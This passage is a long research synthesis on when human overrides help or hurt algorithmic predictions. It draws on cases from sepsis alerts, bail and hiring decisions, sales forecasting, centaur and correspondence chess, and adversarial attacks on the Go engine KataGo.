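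| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any of the four orders as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUC was 0.61 before doctors ordered fluids and 0.53 before they ordered blood cultures. At 0.53, the scores barely separated patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not. The alerts were right 5% of the time, and 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis, so staff would have found about as many cases by checking the same number of patients at random.

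Some accounts have misread these figures. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, writes that the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but 0.87 is the model's AUC, not the share of cases it identified. Even when all scores up to discharge were counted, the model flagged 79% of sepsis cases, and five out of six alerts were wrong.

Researchers call this problem label leakage, because information about the answer leaks into the inputs. Jenna Wiens, one of Kamran's co-authors, suspects that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Doctors give antibiotics to patients they think are infected, so a model trained on past records will give antibiotics a large weight. Antibiotics do correlate with sepsis, but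 an alert based on them doesn't help a doctor who has just ordered them.

Leakage probably does not explain the whole fall. The model also has less data early in a stay. A typical sepsis patient's record contained 22 orders when doctors first acted and 79 when the patient met the definition. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. By that comparison, more than half of the Epic model's loss may come from predicting earlier with less information.

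The scoring method may also have lowered the last figure. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score in the period they counted. Half of the sepsis patients met the definition within five hours, whereas patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours and so may have had far more chances to reach a high score. This could be why the AUC was slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

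### What the doctors did better

The model flagged only one sepsis case in five before doctors acted. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had ordered at least one of the tests or treatments before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The typical lead was 43 minutes for lactate tests and 55 minutes for antibiotics.

It is less clear that doctors were better at telling patients with sepsis from those without it. Kamran and colleagues reported the timing of orders only for patients who had sepsis, so we don't know how often doctors raised false alarms. A doctor who ordered blood cultures for everyone would also have acted before the model in nearly every case.

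The definitions of sepsis also favour doctors. Under Sepsis-3, patients can't count as cases if nobody tested or treated them for infection, even though an alert could help these patients most. Kamran and colleagues used broader criteria, and 228 of their 3,766 sepsis stays had none of the four orders. They did not report how many of those stays the model flagged.

Even a model that correctly predicts when a patient will meet the definition of sepsis can alert doctors too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they wanted to start seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert four hours before the patient met it would have reached them three hours after they wanted to start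 treatment. The survey covered only eight cases, and clinicians answering questions about sepsis are more likely to think of it than those on a busy ward.

Doctors could also predict some of the model's errors. A doctor who suspects sepsis but has not yet entered an order can expect the score to be too low, so the first version was probably not efficient relative to the doctors treating those patients. If the doctor then orders antibiotics and the score jumps, the increase partly reflects the doctor's own opinion. A doctor who took it as independent confirmation would be counting the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did with the shadow on an X-ray.

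### When dismissing an alert is right

Neither Michigan study recorded how doctors responded to alerts. In the 2021 counts, 88 of every 100 patients who triggered an alert did not have sepsis. Nine or ten had sepsis and received timely antibiotics anyway, and two or three had sepsis but did not get timely antibiotics. A doctor who dismissed every alert would have been right 88% of the time, and overrides raise accuracy when more than half of them are right.

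Whether staff are right to dismiss an alert also depends on what they would have to do in response. Checking a patient takes a few minutes, and a hospital might accept 38 checks to reach one patient who would otherwise have waited too long for antibiotics. Starting treatment based on an alert alone is much harder to justify, because most of those patients would receive antibiotics they did not need. Frequent false alarms also make staff less likely to look at the next alert, so they could miss the two or three patients the system might have helped.

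### One model in many hospitals

Hundreds of hospitals had installed the Epic Sepsis Model before researchers outside Epic had tested it adequately. More than 100 health care organizations still used the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results and three after Epic released a replacement. This wide use is not evidence that the model was accurate, because it came with record software that hospitals already had, and guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems also commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

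Results from one hospital may not hold in another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the model's first version, though the tests differed in method as well as in patients. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient visits. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

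Evidence on the first version's benefits is also mixed. In its reply to the 2021 study, Epic cited 4% lower sepsis mortality with the same model at Prisma Health, another health system. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis received antibiotics no sooner with the model than without it.

### Epic's second version

The replacement, released in 2022, adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. Hospitals can also train it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared both versions on 227,091 visits to four health systems, using Sepsis-3. The second version did better at all four:

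| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before the patient met the definition | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before doctors acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead over doctors, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

(The third row uses a cut-off that catches 60% of the sepsis cases at each site. The fourth covers only cases that the model flagged correctly.)

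The AUC hardly fell when the researchers counted only scores from before the doctors' first order, so the new version seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions. It also flagged some patients hours before their doctors acted. But an early flag doesn't prove a patient already needed treatment, since a frail patient may score high well before any infection begins.

The jump from 0.47 to at least 0.80 exaggerates the improvement. Kamran and colleagues studied patients admitted to hospital, while the newer study also included people who visited an emergency department and went home, many of whom are easy to rank as low risk. At Emory and MetroHealth, which had the highest AUCs, half of all visits lasted about five hours or less. The first version also had higher AUCs on these patients, between 0.65 and 0.84 before they met the sepsis definition.

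Dutta and colleagues' results show how much the mix of patients matters. They ran the second version on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024 without showing staff its scores. Its AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The AUC also varied with the definition of sepsis, from 0.94 under the criteria that the US government uses to judge hospitals' sepsis care to 0.85 under those it uses for public health surveillance.

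The silent test, which hid the scores from staff, also avoids a problem in the four-site study, where staff could see the alerts. A doctor who responds to an alert by ordering a culture and antibiotics helps make the patient count as a Sepsis-3 case, which makes the alert look right. Dutta and colleagues found no fall in AUC when they stopped counting at the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but it fell to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order. The second version can therefore still rank patients before doctors act, though less well than its headline figures suggest.

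False alarms remain common. At one cut-off in the silent test, the model caught 82% of the Sepsis-3 cases, and staff would have had to check about nine patients for each case caught. The figure was similar in the 2021 test, at eight patients, but the first version caught only 33% of the cases. The newer study excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients because they met the definition in their first hour without a blood count, and the model can't give a reliable score that early without one.

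### Alerts tested on patient care

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, has a better reputation than Epic's first model. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a study that followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Mortality was lower when a clinician promptly confirmed the alert.

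The study did not randomly assign patients to prompt or late confirmation. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner for patients with more obvious sepsis, or on wards with more staff, and either could affect survival. Clinicians also decided which alerts to accept, so the result is evidence about assisted experts rather than about TREWS alone. Mirugwe attributes much of the difference between TREWS and Epic's model to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design TREWS, but notes that the systems also differ in their training data, what they predict and the support hospitals gave them.

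Randomized trials of other alerts have had mixed results. In one, which the same review describes, 598 emergency patients with sepsis received either standard care or care with a warning flag in their record and an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the flag and message, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care, and patients in the alert group spent slightly more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. Because the flag and the pharmacist were tested together, their effects can't be separated. In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46.

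The size of these gains depends partly on how quickly doctors already act. An alert could save little time for the Thai doctors, who were already treating half of their patients within 50 minutes, but more at the other hospital, where treatment took three hours. Still, slow treatment doesn't guarantee that an alert will help. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions*, another 2026 review, includes a trial by Scott and colleagues in which sites, in random order, switched on alerts for septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis. About 39% of patients received early treatment whether or not staff could see the alerts.

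## Simple formulas that experts also fail to improve

Experts' overrides were failing to improve accuracy before modern AI, even with formulas much simpler than Epic's sepsis model. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared trained professionals with statistical formulas on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a student would get good grades. The formulas used a few facts about each person, and in nearly all the studies they did at least as well as the professionals. Later researchers studied cases in which judges, managers and sales planners saw a formula's answer and changed it.

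### Formulas with equal weights

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled research on human health and behaviour since Meehl's review. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts. They were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and about as accurate in most of the others. Most of the studies compared a formula with an expert who had not seen the formula's answer, so they don't show whether the expert could have improved it.

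In the 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that a formula can be very crude and still beat experts. He gave every fact the same weight:

*score* = *z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃

Each *z* is a person's value on one measure, minus the average and divided by the standard deviation, so that exam marks and grades count equally despite their different scales. For graduate students at the University of Oregon, Dawes added up test scores, college grades and the quality of the student's college. The total had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings professors gave the students years later, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgments, even though the committee had the whole application to read. Even formulas with random weights tended to beat the experts, as long as each fact counted in the right direction. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which facts matter but poor at combining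 them. Someone who gives grades a lot of weight for one applicant and little for the next adds errors that a fixed formula avoids.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the committee. Only admitted students could receive later ratings, and because the committee had admitted those it rated highly, its ratings of them were all fairly similar. That lowers the correlation between its ratings and the later ones.

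### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for overrides. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he has a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should override the formula, because broken legs are too rare for it to include, but this one is easy to verify and means he almost certainly won't go.

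Most of what experts notice is less decisive than a broken leg. If the man only has a cold, his chance of going might fall from 90% to 70%. An observer who then predicts that he'll stay at home is using real information but will be wrong 70% of the time. Suppose the observer overrides the formula 20 times, 5 for broken legs and 15 for colds. On average, the formula would have been wrong in all 5 broken-leg cases and 4.5 of the cold cases, so the observer gets 9.5 predictions right, one fewer than the formula would have. If the observer could change the probability to 70% instead of having to answer yes or no, the forecast would improve in both situations.

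### Judges who override a bail formula

Bail judges decide whether defendants can go home before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 of these judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. By law, the judges were to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. A formula added up points for facts such as age, earlier arrests and parole status, and recommended detention for the riskiest 16% of cases. The judges also saw details such as the full charges, the defendant's address and any warnings from a court officer. They overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations.

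These overrides are hard to score because a defendant in jail has almost no opportunity for misconduct. If a judge detains someone whom the formula would have released, nobody finds out which decision was right. Angelova and colleagues first tried two extreme assumptions, that none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct and that all of them would have. Between these extremes, the share of judges who did worse than the formula could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

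They narrowed this range by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Each judge saw a similar mix of defendants, but some released over 95% of them and others little more than 70%. The researchers took all defendants below a certain risk score and plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, where every outcome would be known, to estimate the misconduct rate if the court had released everyone below that score. They repeated this for other scores so that they could compare each judge with the formula at the judge's own release rate, without penalizing judges for being more lenient than the formula. For example, they compared a judge who released 85% of defendants with a formula that released the 85% with the lowest scores.

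By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the formula, and on average their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. The remaining 10% did better than the formula. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though that figure has a standard error of 14 points. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in the 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

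The results depend on the line. Misconduct was 15.9% among the defendants whom judges released, and the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7% if judges had released everybody. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply a rate of only about 9% among those they detained. Judges would then have been jailing safer people than they released, which seems unlikely for the group as a whole. An error of one point in the 14.7% would shift the 9% by about six points, so the judges may have done better than these estimates suggest. The main finding depends less on the line. When Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made the extreme assumptions about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the formula. Weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society gave 91%.

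The judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, did better against their risk score, but in that study they could gain an advantage simply by being more lenient than the score. Comparing the two at equal release rates removes that advantage.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the formula no less often than the others. They had similar experience, politics and legal training, although they were less likely to be former police officers. Both groups used the facts in the formula in much the same way, so they probably differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, neither of which predicted misconduct well. In a survey, they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

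The weaker judges also released fewer defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed.

Some of the better judges' success may come from the release conditions they set rather than from prediction. They set money bail less often and more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions, which may themselves prevent misconduct. The "better" group is also loosely defined, because it includes every judge whom the researchers could not class as worse than the formula with at least 90% probability.

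A more sophisticated formula would have helped little. Angelova and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on the same facts, and it lowered misconduct by another 0.4 points on average, a sixth of the reduction the court would have achieved by applying the simple formula without overrides.

Overrides remain common in bail courts. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) reports on research by John Jay College in New York City, where an assessment recommended unconditional release for nearly 80% of people charged with felonies. Judges followed that advice about half the time for nonviolent felonies and less than a third of the time for violent ones. These figures don't measure whether the judges or the assessment was more accurate.

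### Managers who overrule a job test

Employers have the same gap in their data as courts, since they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. According to an earlier draft, the firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, and new workers then stayed about 15% longer.

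Managers could still overrule the hiring test. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who did so more often made worse hires on average. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that these decisions often reflect bias or mistakes rather than better knowledge of the applicants.

The comparison doesn't require guesses about the people who were turned down, but managers who ignore the test may also train or treat their staff badly, which would be another reason for staff to leave sooner. An average also can't rule out that some managers had good reasons for particular exceptions.

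### Planners who adjust sales forecasts

Companies see what they sell whether or not anyone changed the forecast, so researchers can score these overrides directly. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies: a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. Their software mostly used variants of exponential smoothing, which in its simplest form is:

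*new forecast* = *a* × *latest sales* + (1 − *a*) × *previous forecast*

When *a* is 0.2, a product with a forecast of 100 units and sales of 150 gets a new forecast of 110. The formula uses only the product's past sales, so it can't account for a promotion next month. Planners met to discuss the forecasts and changed those they thought were wrong.

At the three manufacturers, these changes improved accuracy on average, but the benefit came from lowering forecasts. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, an earlier paper on the same companies, give the errors before and after the planners' changes:

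| Planners' change | Average error, formula | Average error, planners | Median error, formula | Median error, planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the forecast | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Lowered the forecast | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |

(Errors as a percentage of actual sales, at the three manufacturers.)

When planners raised a forecast, the median error fell slightly, but some of them overshot so badly that the average error rose by a third. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, blame optimism, some of it picked up from colleagues in sales and marketing. Large increases were in the right direction 74% of the time and small ones 55%, compared with 79% and 63% for decreases. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners risk a large change only when they have solid information, and make many of the small ones to show they are doing their job.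 Weather forecasters also gained more from large changes to temperature forecasts than from small ones.

They calculate that the planners' changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points, and that a ban on raising forecasts would have increased the reduction to more than 20 points. The 20-point figure seems to be an average over the lowered forecasts alone. Averaged over all the forecasts that planners changed, the reduction would have been about 9 points, still more than double the planners' actual result.

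The planners knew something about the formula's errors. Where they raised a forecast, the formula's figure was typically 9.8% too low and theirs was 9.4% too high, so they adjusted in the right direction but about twice as far as they should have. Where they lowered a forecast, the formula's figure was typically 14.0% too high and theirs was 2.2% too low. The formula was therefore not efficient relative to these planners, even though their upward adjustments increased the average error.

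They may not have needed inside information to see which way the formula was off, because a glance at the latest sales figures could have shown them. For the same products, forecasts that just repeated the previous month's sales had almost no typical bias in either direction.

Fildes and Goodwin found that the retailer's planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, which is more than expected sales. The planners appeared to do far worse when scored against actual sales, with the average error rising from 32% to 65% when they raised a forecast. But a sensible stock level would also look like a bad forecast on that measure. The planners had never defined which of the two they were producing, so colleagues could easily have mistaken a stock level for a sales forecast.

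### Recent work on adjustments

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products, and upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm. The study found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. They seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. Statistically correcting for the planners' usual bias improved their forecasts.

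Other researchers have tried to keep planners' knowledge while limiting how far they can change the forecast. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) finds that planners misjudge the size of increases, and proposes a method that involves them less. The method performed about as well as more traditional ones and saved 38% of planning time in an online experiment. In *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, forecasts were more accurate when software learned how much weight to give human judgment than when people adjusted the forecasts themselves.

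Better software may not make planners adjust forecasts less. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes a study of about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer. Managers reacted more strongly to errors from AI than to errors from a traditional system, and they made larger changes when the AI did badly.

The best result for human overrides comes from a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025) reports that profits were 4.92% higher when merchants could override the forecasts that went into an inventory program than when they could not. Higher profits don't necessarily mean more accurate forecasts, since a merchant who gets a few expensive parts right can raise profits even if the average forecast gets worse.

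People have information that these formulas lack, but their overrides can still make the predictions less accurate. A planner who knows about next month's promotion can raise the forecast too far, and a judge who reads the court officer's warnings can also be swayed by a missing telephone number.

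## Chess and Go after engines stopped needing human partners

Overrides are easier to judge in chess than in bail or hiring, because every game ends in an undisputed win, draw or loss. Chess programs, called engines, have beaten the best human players since the mid-2000s. For some years a person who chose among an engine's suggestions could still do better than the engine alone. Players call such a team a centaur. By 2017 centaurs had almost no advantage left, although engines for both chess and Go still made some errors that people could recognize.

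A chess or Go engine chooses which move to recommend by evaluating the positions that could follow, and each evaluation is a prediction of the game's result. Many chess engines give evaluations in pawns, where +1 is an advantage worth about one extra pawn and +7 normally means a certain win. Other engines give probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. People override an engine when they play a move other than the one it ranks first.

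### From Kasparov's match to the freestyle tournaments

In June 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player using a computer. Kasparov called this "advanced chess". The six-game match ended 3–3. No engine played alone, so the match could not show whether a human partner made an engine stronger.

Later "freestyle" tournaments allowed any kind of help and also let engines play by themselves. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a large one in 2005 with three ordinary computers. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they beat a grandmaster and his strong partner 2.5–1.5 in the final, and some of their opponents had ratings 1,000 points higher. Ratings predict a player's average score per game, with a draw counting as half a point:

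*expected score* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Here *d* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. With a lead of 1,000 points, a grandmaster playing without computers should score 99.7%.

In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) drew the general lesson from this result that "weak human + machine + better process" beats both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process. The result is well documented, but the lesson rests on one tournament with a four-game final.

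The winners were weak at ordinary chess but skilled at using engines. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they describe long opening preparation and a detailed knowledge of how each engine evaluated different kinds of position. Stephen had tested the opening of the decisive game in hundreds of online games. On move 23 of that game, nearly every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first, but the pair moved their queen instead, expecting this to force the opposing queen to a worse square. They won, but one game isn't enough to establish that the override was the reason.

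Engines playing alone did badly in the 2005 PAL/CSS Freestyle chess tournament. Two entries using Hydra, a chess supercomputer, went out before the quarter-finals. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that a grandmaster with a weaker computer "completely outclassed" the only engine still playing without human help.

Two years later the gap had mostly closed. Nickel (2007) reports in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that about half of the 112 participants in the sixth event of the series let their engines play automatically. One of these engines, Rybka on 32 processors, came first in the main event. Five of the ten qualifiers Nickel lists were engines playing alone, so engines and centaurs qualified at about the same rate. No grandmaster qualified, and the 2005 winners came 54th. But Rybka's author, Vasik Rajlich, who had played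 the main event as a centaur, won the final.

### The tournaments of 2014 and 2017

Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, gives separate results for games between centaurs and engines after 18 of the tournament's 29 rounds. They work out as follows:

| Centaurs playing | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| Either | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

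The centaurs played White more often, which gave them an advantage because White moves first. If they had played White and Black equally often, they would have scored about 54%, equivalent to a rating lead of about 30 points. Chance could account for a lead that small over 96 games, and differences in computers and opening preparation could also have contributed. The centaurs won four games, lost four and drew 22 against a privately developed engine on powerful hardware.

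In one 2014 game, several engines rated a position as level. The centaur playing Black accepted their rating and exchanged pieces into an equal endgame, missing a winning queen check. In later tests on an ordinary computer, the engine Stockfish took three minutes to find the check, and its rival Houdini took 80 minutes to show even a tiny advantage. But when someone entered the first few moves by hand, Stockfish found the key sacrifice in about half a minute. Centaurs could thus add strength by choosing which lines an engine searched, much as structural biologists improve AlphaFold's predictions by changing its inputs.

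In 2017 an engine called Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes. In the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, Ozymandias and Steamhammer give performance ratings from late in the event. Zor was rated 2600, and the best centaur (a human playing with an engine) to have played every round was rated 2589. Under the rating formula, an 11-point rating lead gives an expected score of 51.6%. Zor had scored 11.5 points from 20 games and the centaur 11, so one mouse slip could have reversed their order. The participant who calculated the ratings also changed some results that he attributed to mouse slips.

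Patrik Schoupal, one of the leading centaurs, concluded that people could no longer suggest anything the engines didn't already see. His comment appears in *$20,000 ICUC*, a forum thread by Thomas A. Anderson, carldaman and Ozymandias. Another participant thought centaurs were still better, but by a negligible margin.

The 2017 results give no reason to believe the writer James Bridle's 2018 claim that an average player with an average computer could beat the most sophisticated supercomputer. They are also too close to establish that the human partner was bound to become "a net liability", as the essayist Gwern argues in a comment reproduced in *Gwern about centaurs*.

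### Correspondence chess

Players in the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) have days to think about each move and may use engines. Draws have become far more common in its world championship finals, as these examples from the records of the CCLA, an American correspondence league, and from the ICCF show:

| Final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 43.3% |
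| 20th | 2004–11 | 67.6% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 92.6% |

The last two figures understate the change. According to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games in that final. Of the 120 games that did not involve him, 116 were draws. According to Tani's 2025 *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, all ten wins in the 33rd final followed the sudden death of a player, former champion Aleksandr Dronov. The other players drew all 120 games among themselves, and ten of them now share the title. Tani's 2026 report shows that 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished by August 2026, all in draws.

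Players whose overrides still improved much on the engines' moves should occasionally beat opponents who mostly follow an engine. The draws suggest that such wins are rare. But no engine plays alone in these finals, and an improvement too small to win a game wouldn't show up in the results. Chess is also probably a draw when both sides play well, in which case even a perfect player couldn't beat a good engine.

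A finer scoring system might reveal smaller differences. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) describes a test tournament that began in November 2025. When a game is drawn, the player with more material at the end gets three points and the opponent gets one, instead of two each.

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, describes what he contributed. He won only two of his 16 games in that final, one of them because of a clerical error. In an earlier game, engines of the time favored castling, which led to an endgame with an extra pawn. Edwards saw that his opponent could then draw by blocking the dark squares, so he moved a rook instead and won the resulting endgame.

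Edwards thinks that neural-network engines have since made such wins much harder. He thinks people may still be better at planning long manoeuvres when the pawns are locked in place. He tried this against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final and needed 37 moves to induce a single pawn advance. The next stage would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is long enough for either player to claim a draw. He changed his plan, and the game was drawn.

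In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), Edwards calls his new ideas "computer checked but human inspired". He is a champion describing his own games, and nobody knows how an engine alone would have scored in his place.

### Fortresses that engines misjudge

The dark-square blockade that Edwards avoided is related to a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break. An engine that looks ahead a limited number of moves keeps finding positions in which one side has more material, and may rate them as winning for that side. A person can sometimes see that none of the attacker's pieces can get through.

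*Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that chess on a five-by-five board is a draw with best play. An adapted version of Stockfish gave evaluations of up to +6 in some positions known to be completely equal, which people would find easy to hold. However, its developers had designed those evaluations for full-sized chess.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game from an engine championship in which Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, built a fortress against Stockfish. Stockfish evaluated one position at +7 after examining 11 billion positions, and its evaluation stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, but the game was drawn. A related network gave the same position a 76% chance of a draw, so people are no longer the only ones who can recognize fortresses.

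Once the fortress was complete, Stockfish's prediction was badly wrong, but no other move would have won. Someone who recognized the fortress could have corrected the prediction without improving the result. An override would have helped only if a centaur had foreseen the fortress and chosen a different line before it formed, as Edwards did with his rook.

In the *$20,000 ICUC* thread in 2017, Thomas Zipproth, who compiles computer-checked opening moves, wrote that engines judged positions well except for very closed positions, fortresses and some endgames, which came up too rarely to matter much in tournaments. *Diversifying AI* (2023) collects puzzles that are hard for engines, including a fortress of a kind familiar to human players. Chess programmers update their engines often, so examples from 2024 and earlier don't show how many of these positions late-2026 versions still get wrong.

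### The encircled groups that beat KataGo

KataGo plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained another program specifically to beat it. That program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although it was not a strong Go player in general.

The attacking program lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a loop. The attacker then gradually encloses the loop from outside. KataGo does not defend the loop until it is too late, and loses so many stones that it loses the game. The attack could succeed even when KataGo used ten million "visits", or steps of search, for each move.

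One of the researchers, an amateur Go player, learned the attack and convincingly beat several superhuman Go programs without a computer's help. Anyone who knows the attack can predict that KataGo will overrate its chances when such a loop forms, and can name moves that would save the stones. KataGo was therefore not efficient relative to these people, in its evaluations or its moves, even though it would beat all of them in ordinary games.

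A human partner still might not make KataGo noticeably stronger in ordinary play. Suppose KataGo loses one game in 1,000 because of such a loop. A partner who stepped in at the right moment would save that game, but a single bad override in the other 999 could cancel the gain. But an opponent who knows the weakness can try to create a loop in every game. Weather forecasters don't face this problem, because no opponent steers the weather toward the situations that a model handles worst.

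KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results. The researchers trained the attacking program further against the retrained versions:

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The attacker used a different variation of the loop against each version, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure progress from one version to the next. Both rates are well below the rate against the original KataGo, which suggests that retraining made the attack harder. But retraining had not removed the weakness by May 2024, even though the researchers considered the positions easy for a person to play correctly.

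## What the cases share and where they differ

The nine cases mostly follow the same pattern, but for different reasons. Overrides tend to lower accuracy when the AI is better at the task than the people are, and to raise it when the people are better. Forecasters, doctors, judges and chess players do such different work that this pattern could be a coincidence, but it also appeared in experiments pooled from many other tasks.

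### Results pooled from many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. This is the journal version of the review that described the experiments on hotel reviews and birds. It expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly:

*g* = (*score of people with AI* − *score of the better of the two alone*) / *standard deviation*

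A negative *g* means that people with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone.

| Experiments | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| Choosing from a fixed set of answers | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended work, such as text | +0.19 |

(The last figure rests on 34 results and could be due to chance.)

In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Where the AI alone was more accurate than people alone, the −0.54 is therefore a rough measure of how much accuracy the overrides lost. Where people alone were more accurate, they did even better with the AI's help, so their lead over the AI alone must have grown.

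The loss seemed to be shrinking in newer work. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the same review found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. But the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers generative AI and almost entirely different studies, found an average effect of −0.35 across 54 experiments, or −0.20 without eight outliers. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways.

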